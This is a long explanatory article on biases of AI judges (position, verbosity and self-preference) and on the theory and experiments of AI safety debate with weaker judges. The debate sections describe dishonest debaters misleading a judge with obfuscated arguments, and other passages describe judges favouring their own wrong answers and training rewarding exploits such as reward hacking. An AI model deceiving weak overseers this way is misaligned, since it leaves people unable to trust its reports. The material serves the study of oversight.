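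A verdict may also change at random. Yagubyan gave two small OpenAI judges the same comparison 50 times at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. If every question had that rate, two runs would disagree almost a quarter of the time without any position bias. Random changes should favour the first and second positions about equally often, so changed verdicts that mostly favour one position are better evidence of position bias than low consistency. Repeating each order several times also helps to separate position bias from randomness.

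### Whether stronger judges are less biased

In 2023 the strongest judge was also the most consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared GPT-4o with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that answer order still affects small models more.

Xu and colleagues' fifteen judges don't fit this pattern. The researchers expressed position bias as a shift in the log-odds of picking the first answer. The shift was +0.95 for GPT-5.1, +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and +1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given two equally good answers, Opus 4.8 would therefore pick the first about four times as often as the second. The much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a shift of only −0.08.

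Each set in this experiment had 30 answers built from true and false statements, and only five were entirely correct. The strong judges, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6, still put exactly those five at the top. A moderate position bias mostly affects close comparisons, and a strong judge sees a large gap between a correct answer and a flawed one. The bias could matter more when comparing two very good models.

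The link with strength was clearer for verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer text regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues tested this by taking 23 answers with a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list in front of it, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Xu and colleagues added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to half of their answers, chosen independently of quality. The added clauses raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.98 to 1.78 with five cheaper judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. At 1.78, a padded answer beats an equally good plain one about six times out of seven. The increase was 0.14 with GPT-5.1 and 0.05 with Opus 4.8. Because of this bias, counting wins with the cheaper judges recovered only 50–80% of the five best answers, and more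 comparisons did not help.

The evidence for the strongest models is limited because Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one set of answers. Soumik also found a less orderly pattern on 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other, with no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (one of the strongest judges in that study), +0.24 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

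Formatting had an even larger effect there. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content (+0.40 to +0.76). Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, so human preference doesn't fully explain the judges' preference. A stronger judge may well be less biased, but a developer can't know that without testing it on the task at hand.

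### Remedies and when they fail

The most cautious remedy is to run both orders and call a split verdict a tie. In the worked example, this gives 30 wins each and 40 ties, which is the right result for two equal models. However, it doubles the number of judge calls, and it records a split verdict as a tie even when one answer is better.

Soumik tried the tie rule on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people sometimes call a tie, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a set of pairs where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks attractive, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so the rule discarded correct verdicts along with the biased ones.

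A split verdict often still contains useful information. Suppose a judge gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and 40% when X comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 65% in favour of X. Wang and colleagues compared averaging the probabilities before deciding with combining two finished verdicts. On RewardBench, averaging raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.7% to 73.1%, while GPT-4o gained less than one point in a similar comparison. Averaging requires the judge's probabilities, which a written verdict doesn't provide.

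Another approach is to prevent splits. When Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 reason step by step and score each answer against a rubric, the tie rule produced ties on 12.5% of MT-Bench pairs instead of 32.8%. Agreement with people was 69.5%, up from 58.0% with a plain prompt and one order.

Random order needs only one judgment per pair. The advantage of coming first cancels out over many pairs, and in the worked example each model wins about 50. But random order doesn't correct any single verdict, which matters in RLAIF, where each verdict is a training reward. It also makes real differences between models look smaller. With Haiku 4.5 as judge on the summaries, position alone would decide about 79% of the pairs, and each model would win half of those. Even a model that won all the other pairs would win only about 60% overall.

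Statistical correction estimates the bias and removes it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give every answering model a quality score s and every judge a position effect b:

log-odds that the first answer wins = s(first) − s(second) + b

The log-odds in favour of X are its quality lead over Y plus b when X comes first, and the lead minus b when X comes second. The lead is half the sum of the two log-odds, and b is half their difference. In the example with 90% and 40%, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, so the lead is 0.90 and b is 1.30. This lead corresponds to a 71% preference for X, slightly more than the 65% average of the two percentages.

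When a judge sees a pair in only one order, a high quality score and a large position effect look the same. The simplest solution is to show some pairs, not necessarily all, in both orders. But if a developer always puts a new model first against several older ones, and never compares the older ones with each other, no amount of data can separate the new model's quality from the bias. Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive judges with only 5% of comparisons in the reverse order. Pooling the verdicts without regard to order predicted human preferences much worse than before, while the methods that modelled order stayed stable.

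Swap tests don't work for verbosity bias because swapping the order leaves the answers' lengths unchanged. If long answers win more often, the judge may favour length or the long answers may be better. Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't distinguish the two explanations, and in their experiments, 26 times as many comparisons provided no further evidence. Any correction has to assume how length relates to quality, typically that the two are unrelated.

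That assumption held for the constructed answers, where correcting for length let the cheaper judges recover 76–100% of the best five. It failed for real news summaries, where human raters tended to prefer the longer ones. Correcting for length there reduced recovery of the best summaries from 52% to 43%.

A developer can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any preference between them must come from length or position. The other is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In Xu and colleagues' tests, no harmful correction passed this check when it used ten or more labels, but helpful corrections passed only 59% of the time even with 40 labels.

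### Speaking order in debate

In a safety debate, order determines both which arguments each debater can answer and where each argument appears in the transcript that the judge reads.

When debaters take turns, the one who speaks last has an advantage, because nobody can rebut the final statement. In the vacation example from Irving and colleagues, each new statement changes which destination looks better, so the judge would always side with whoever spoke last. The opening speaker can choose the issue but has to argue before seeing the other side's case, so the last speaker probably gains more. A judge's position bias would add to this advantage if it favours the second position and reduce it if it favours the first.

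A judge that always sides with the last speaker would score 100% accuracy if the side with the correct answer always spoke last, and 0% if that side always spoke first. An experiment with a fixed speaking order can therefore make debate look much better or worse than it is.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had both debaters write at the same time. In each of three rounds, a debater saw the arguments from earlier rounds but not the one its opponent was writing. Neither side had the last word, so the researchers could put the two arguments in either order. Model judges read every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped. In a debate with alternating turns, swapping positions would put replies before the arguments they answer, so experimenters have to run the debate again with the other side speaking first.

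When debaters submit their turns simultaneously, they can't respond to each other until the next round and can't answer each other's final arguments, so a debater can save a misleading claim for the end.

Khan and colleagues also swapped the answers that the debaters defended, because some answers are easier to argue for. If a debater wins 70% of the time with one set of answers and 40% with the opposite set, its fair win rate is the average, 55%. To limit verbosity bias, they capped each argument at 150 words. Such limits matter more in training, where a critic can learn to exploit a judge's preference for length.

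None of these controls helps a judge that misunderstands the argument. If a judge can't follow a correct proof and finds a flawed one convincing, it will choose the flawed one in both orders, and the swap test will count the verdict as consistent. In the mathematics gradings described earlier, GPT-4 failed 14 times on ten pairs of answers, each shown in both orders, so it must have failed on at least four pairs in both orders.

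Suppose a judge reads 100 debates in both orders and is right both times on 50, wrong both times on 30, and right in only one order on 20. If it saw each debate once, in a random order, it would be right about 60% of the time. Even if a correction for position bias settled all 20 split debates correctly, accuracy would reach only 70%. Getting the other 30 right would take a clearer refutation or a judge better able to follow it.

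## Tests of whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A swap test, which shows a judge the same two answers in both orders, doesn't detect this, because the judge can pick its own answer both times. The usual measure is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers, minus the win rate that people, other judges or an answer key give them.

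Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, then judge the answers in pairs. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer 73% of the time, although that answer was correct only 66% of the time, a self-preference of 7 percentage points.

A strong judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the test also needs the win rate that other judges give those answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-72B with Llama-3.1-70B on open-ended questions. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0% and a panel of three other models gave them 54.5%. Qwen therefore appears to favour itself slightly when compared with Llama, but to underrate itself by 2.2 points when compared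 with the panel.

The measure also misleads when the judge is unreliable. Suppose a judge has no preference for its own text and gets 75% of its verdicts right, whoever wrote the answers. If its own answers are better on 80 of 100 questions, it picks them 65 times (60 correctly and 5 by mistake), so it seems to underrate itself by 15 points. If its own answers are better on only 20 questions, it picks them 35 times (15 correctly and 20 by mistake), so it seems to overrate itself by 15 points.

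### Comparisons with people

Zheng and colleagues also looked for self-preference when they compared model judges with human raters in 2023. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 points higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. However, the judges also favoured some of the other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the models preferred their own answers. They thought a controlled test would be hard to run because it would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

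*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used a larger set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models tested. Three of the eight agreed with people more often when people preferred the other answer. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

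The gap probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 comparisons. If GPT-4 really was better nearly that often, some of the 278 votes against it were probably close calls or mistakes, and an unbiased judge would have disagreed with some of them too.

### Questions with known answers

Questions with checkable answers avoid the problem of unreliable votes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. When exactly one of the two answers is correct, a judge that picks its own shows legitimate self-preference if its answer is correct and harmful self-preference if it is wrong.

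When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a mathematics problem, the choice was legitimate 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. If a model's answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, then 96% of its choices would be legitimate even if it always picked itself. A high share of legitimate choices therefore doesn't mean that a judge can catch its own mistakes.

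Chen, Wei and colleagues found that better problem-solvers made fewer mistakes but, as judges, favoured their own wrong answers more often, most clearly in mathematics and general knowledge. Mahbub and Feng found the same in the three largest of their five models.

However, a judge can choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself, because a judge that got the question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They compared how often the judge chose each one over the same competing answer, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

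On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time and the substitutes about 42.7% of the time, a self-preference of 19.3 points. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B preferred its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time but chose the substitutes slightly more often, which leaves no self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, on 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured.

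The control also clears up a disagreement about model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, because Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters overrated itself by 41.7 points and the 14-billion version by only 2.1. But when Roytburg and colleagues tested the smallest model on the same kind of question, it picked its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers just as often. Guessing would produce the same pattern, and it greatly inflates the win rate of a model whose answers are rarely the better ones.

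With the control in place, self-preference on MMLU rose with each increase in Qwen2.5's size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The figures for the largest models are uncertain because strong models get few questions wrong. Qwen2.5-72B had only 50 wrong answers on MMLU and 20 in mathematics. Another weakness is that a substitute may be more obviously wrong than the judge's own answer. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but noisier.

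### Checks against a rubric

A judge that grades with a rubric never has to choose between its own answer and another model's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this removes self-preference. In one experiment, the judge read a program and decided whether it would pass a particular test, and the researchers ran the program to get the true result. They then divided the rate at which each judge said its own failing programs would pass by the same rate for failing programs from unrelated models.

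GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, gpt-oss-120B about 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.8. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts right. A judge could have a ratio of 20 if it wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models'. It would make few mistakes overall, but most of them would benefit its own work.

Models that program better may make subtler mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that the twelve judges found about equally hard to assess, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B fell to about 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explained much of its apparent self-preference there. Even GPT-5's result need not mean that it prefers its own code. As a judge, it may miss the same bugs that it missed while writing the program, which has the same effect on the scores.

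On simpler instructions, such as "no commas", the bias was small. Eleven of the twelve judges had average ratios above 1, but only two of these ratios were statistically significant. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics or single scores, perhaps because a judge can more easily recognise its own answer next to another model's.

### Judges that underrate themselves

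Some judges rate their own answers lower than other judges do, and some rate them higher. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's rating of itself with the average rating other judges gave it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4o rated itself well below the other judges' average, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself far above it.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers over others of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and answers within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answer with equal ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a preselected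 answer both times when neither answer was its own. The difference was 31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat (74% minus 43%) and −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (19% minus 42%). Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed little preference either way.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a cue. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so a judge could recognise its own work only by its choices. The models then scored all 300 selections without being told which model had made each one. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

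| Test | Reference for the judge's rating of itself | Highest self-rating | Lowest self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UDA* | Average rating from other judges | GLM-4-Flash, +90% | GPT-4o, −38% |
| Yang and colleagues | The judge's choices between other models' equal answers | LongCat-Flash-Chat, +31 points | Claude Sonnet 4.5, −23 points |
| Pombal and colleagues, medical answers | Majority of five judges, allowing for overall leniency | Gemma 3 4B, +10.9 points out of 100 | Gemma 3 12B, −2.1 points |
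| Chae and colleagues, no labels | The judge's scores for other models' selections | Kimi K2.6, +1.09 on a 7-point scale | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, −0.90 |

The rows use different scales, so only the signs are comparable. Strong models err in both directions. GPT-5 overrated its own medical answers by 4.6 points, which could change the order of a leaderboard, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated their own answers.

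Each result also depends on its reference. If GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro overrate answers like Claude's, Claude would seem to underrate itself even if its verdicts were fair. Yang and colleagues had three experts group 1,000 answers, mostly close cases, by quality. The experts agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs.

The raw differences in Chae and colleagues' study came mostly from the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections high scores, but nearly every other judge scored them highly too. In an analysis that adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. An analysis of all ten judges also found no significant average effect, but the effect varied widely between judges, so an average near zero can hide opposite biases.

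### True and false labels

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they matched its own selections with other models' selections that it had scored about the same. They presented each selection as "your own selection" in some trials and as the work of "another language model" in others.

Judges scored the same selections 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. The model that had actually made the selection had almost no effect (0.02 points, not significant). Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

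The effect on overall quality scores was smaller for 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, at 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

Most evaluation prompts don't identify an answer's author. These experiments show how a judge uses this information, but not whether it can work out the author by itself. They matter most for self-refinement, where a model usually knows it is reviewing its own draft.

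### Recognition, familiar text and family resemblance

One proposed cause is that a judge favours its own text because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model recognised its own outputs, the more it preferred them. To test whether recognition causes the preference, they also fine-tuned models to change how well the models recognised their own text. Mahbub and Feng measured a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong.

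Mahbub and Feng then tried to hide from the judge which answer was its own. They had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, which made the judge worse at recognising the answer and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. To check whether the edits had made the answers worse, they showed the edited answers to judges that hadn't written them. Those judges changed their verdicts much less, and human raters found no difference in quality.

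Next, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style left, the judges seem to have picked the answer they agreed with. A judge that has already chosen an option is likely to favour arguments for that option, and rewording them doesn't remove this preference. Mahbub and Feng concluded that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely, because a judge's verdicts always depend on its beliefs about what is correct.

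Style still had its own effect. When Mahbub and Feng paired the competitor's correct option with reasoning written by the judge, the three stronger judges chose that option more often.

A second explanation is that judges rate familiar text highly, so they can favour their own answers without recognising them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human votes at different levels of perplexity. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and they did so about as strongly when neither answer was their own.

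The evidence that familiarity causes self-preference comes mostly from small, older models. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their study. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was linked more strongly to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity. In the label experiment, the same selection received different scores under different labels, and familiarity can't explain that difference. Familiarity may still affect how judges score ordinary, unlabelled text.

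Familiarity would explain why self-preference extends to related models. Gemma 3 4B overrated the medical answers of Gemma 3 12B by 8.5 points and those of Gemma 3 27B by 5.8 points, and underrated GPT-5's by 12.5 points. The Llama 4 judges showed no clear preference for their own family in the same test. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both, which suggests that some of the preference comes from differences in training. Goel and colleagues found that judges also give higher scores to models that share their mistakes, so family preference and shared errors are hard to separate.

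### Mitigations

The simplest precautions are to leave the judge's own model out of the comparison and to remove any text that identifies who wrote each answer. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues recommend in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reserving one model family for judging and never testing systems built on it. They warn that the bias may persist even then, because different families learn from overlapping data.

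When a judge must assess its own answers, disguising them with small changes helps a little. Replacing two words raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 26.8% to 33.5% on questions where its own answer was wrong, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. Both judges still chose their own wrong answers about two-thirds of the time. Across all questions with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3. In tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

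In another approach, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among models with a large bias.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning first made judges less likely to side with their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length improved most. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning. Pombal and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort didn't help in their test with simple instructions.

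In that test, the majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as each member and less biased towards that member's answers, but some bias remained. Adding accurate judges helped more than adding judges from other families.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus of all the judges. On their own questions, self-ratings ranged from −21% to +56% before the adjustment and from −15% to +4% after it. Some narrowing is expected because the network learns to make the judges agree. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is more convincing. However, if most of the judges share a bias, the method will reinforce it.

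### Weaker judges and debates

A judge weaker than the evaluated model is a different model, so it can't favour its own answers, but it can favour a related model's. Gemma 3 4B's generous marks for larger Gemma models are direct evidence of this, although for only one family. Developers often use a small model to judge a larger one from the same family, as in the Gemini RLAIF experiment.

Weaker models are also worse at recognising their own text, and in Mahbub and Feng's tests they showed less harmful self-preference. A weak judge may therefore be less prone to this bias than a strong one, though it makes more mistakes of other kinds.

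In RLAIF, all the answers come from the model in training, so a bonus from the judge changes which answers the model learns to produce only if some answers get a larger bonus than others. If the judge overlooks the kinds of errors that its family tends to make, training will reward those errors. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they have not tested this.

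Mahbub and Feng, Pombal and colleagues, and Roytburg and colleagues tested judges on finished answers instead of debates, so how judges' preference for their own answers affects safety debate has to be inferred. If both debaters are copies of one model, a general preference for that model's style helps both sides equally and can't decide the winner, even if the judge is a third copy.

The judge's agreement with one side doesn't cancel out in this way. In Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing test, both answers were in the same style, as they would be in a debate between copies, and the judges sided even more with the answer they already believed. A judge may do the same when two copies argue for opposite answers. The debater defending the answer the judge would have given alone would then start with an advantage that its opponent would have to overcome with evidence. Familiarity could also favour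 one copy, because arguments for a common misconception may seem more probable to the judge than arguments for a surprising truth.

A proposer-critic debate between different models is more exposed to this bias. A judge that shares a family with only the proposer may accept the proposer's answer too readily and discount valid objections, while one that shares a family with only the critic may reject correct answers. A prompt that identifies one speaker as the judge's own model could have a similar effect, since labels alone changed scores in Chae and colleagues' experiments. An experimenter could check for this by running the same questions twice, with the models' roles swapped, and comparing how often the judge sides with each model.

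## The theory of how debate lets a weaker judge decide

Irving and colleagues claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent that tries to mislead the judge will usually lose to an honest opponent of equal ability, and training both agents to win will teach both to be honest. The judge then only has to recognise a good refutation, which can take far less ability than finding the answer. Theory can show when the claim could hold and how able the judge would have to be.

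### One debate in place of all possible debates

The full argument for an answer can be far too long to read. For example, if every statement in a debate allows ten sensible replies and a debate lasts six statements, there are a million possible debates. Together they contain every point and counterpoint that matters, but the judge reads only one of them.

One debate can be enough because both agents pick their best statement at every turn. If Alice's opening answer is wrong, some reply exposes it, and Bob will make that reply because it wins the game. If Alice wins, either no such reply exists or Bob failed to find it. The result is therefore evidence about the debates that didn't take place, but only if Bob is strong. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't judge a professional's opening move, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, and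 that score is evidence about the move.

The judge has to apply some unusual rules for this to work. An agent that drops one argument for another must lose. In the vacation debate, if Alice proposes Alaska, Bob answers with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. An agent also wins by exposing one flaw in its opponent's case, however many other points the opponent made. Irving and colleagues worried that people would find these rules unnatural, and that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after seeing that the same agent's other point was misleading.

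### From checking answers to judging debates

Irving and colleagues made the argument precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that reads a question q and outputs yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows like a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

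The questions H can solve without help make up the class P. If an adviser supplies evidence x, H can answer the questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, a large Sudoku can be very hard to solve, but a completed grid is easy to check.

Adding an opponent lets the judge decide still harder questions. Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and Alice is right if she has an x that holds up against every y. For example, if the question is which vacation is best, Alice names a destination, Bob tries to name a better one, and the judge only has to compare the two. Each further turn adds another layer to the formula, but the judge still evaluates H only once, at the end. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

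| Turns | Formula | In words | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | The judge answers alone | P |
| 1 | ∃x. H(q, x) | Some piece of evidence convinces the judge | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Some claim survives every objection | Σ₂P |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁. H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | Some claim survives every objection through n turns | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | The same, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE |

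PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns gives the right answer. The proof is short because the formula in the last row is a standard way to characterise PSPACE.

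The theorem assumes that the judge evaluates H without error and that both agents play optimally, which could take an impossible amount of computation. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### Counting primes up to 16

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting the primes in a range. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

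1. Alice splits her count into 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7. Bob disputes the range from 9 to 16.
2. Alice claims 2 primes from 9 to 12 and 1 from 13 to 16. The judge checks that 2 + 1 = 3. Bob disputes 9 to 12.
3. Alice claims 1 prime in 9 to 10 and 1 in 11 to 12. The judge checks that 1 + 1 = 2. Bob disputes 9 to 10.
4. Alice now has to say that 9 is prime and 10 is not. The judge checks that 1 + 0 = 1. Bob disputes 9.
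5. The judge finds that 9 = 3 × 3, and Alice loses.

The judge did four additions and one primality check. The two halves must add up to the total, so if the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob can keep choosing a false half until one number is left. Doubling the range adds one more addition, so a debate about the first million numbers would need about 20 additions and still only one primality check. If Alice had given honest counts, any choices Bob made would have led to a number she had described correctly.

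Bob has to be able to count primes to know which half contains the false count. The judge has to know that 9 is not prime, because a judge who believes it is would let Alice win and accept seven as the answer. Alice can also look for such a mistaken belief in advance and base her lie on it.

### A small test with images

In 2018 Irving and colleagues also tried debate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier they had trained to name a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie. Each named a digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels, three each. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the six pixels better.

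With six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. To win on an image, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about it, so a judge that guessed between the two digits would have scored close to zero.

The liar had to commit to one digit before revealing any pixels. When Irving and colleagues dropped this rule and let the liar win if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies mostly involved a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this happened because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

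The experiment is a favourable case of information asymmetry. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge. The result shows that opposed debaters can select useful evidence for a weak judge, but the judge never had to follow an argument.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could always tell where Alice's count went wrong, but debaters can't always find the error in an argument. In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, people debated physics questions, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong even though neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

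Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an honest opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because a judge who checks one narrow range will almost certainly find no factor there, just as the dishonest debater claimed.

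A correct argument can look much like a flawed one to the judge. If it is long and every step matters, a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere without saying where. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might recognize the dishonest argument in the RSA example, because an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They found no similar clue in the physics debates. There, a debater could build a bad argument by picking a supporting claim that would be about 50% likely even if their answer were wrong, arguing that it implied their answer, and then defending that claim in the same way.

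If neither debater knows where the flaw is, they can only check steps at random. If one wrong step is enough to ruin a 1,000-step argument, a random check may find the flaw only one time in 1,000. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, a random check finds a flaw at least one time in ten. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust debaters of limited power only when an argument is short enough, or robust enough, for random checks to work. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

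The problem also raises the demands on the judge. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99% confident about the smallest claims. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out all her reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob points to one step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw because Bob can check every step by predicting what a person would say about it. The judge's work stays the same however long the record is, and the honest side needs only slightly more computation than it would take to work through the task once. This holds even if the dishonest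 side has unlimited computing power.

The drawback is the length of the record. A model may reach an answer quickly through patterns it learned from a huge amount of data, while a version of its reasoning that a person could check step by step might be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the obvious shortcut, in which Alice writes a brief argument and expands only the step that Bob disputes. But this makes obfuscation possible again, because Alice can include steps that neither agent knows how to check.

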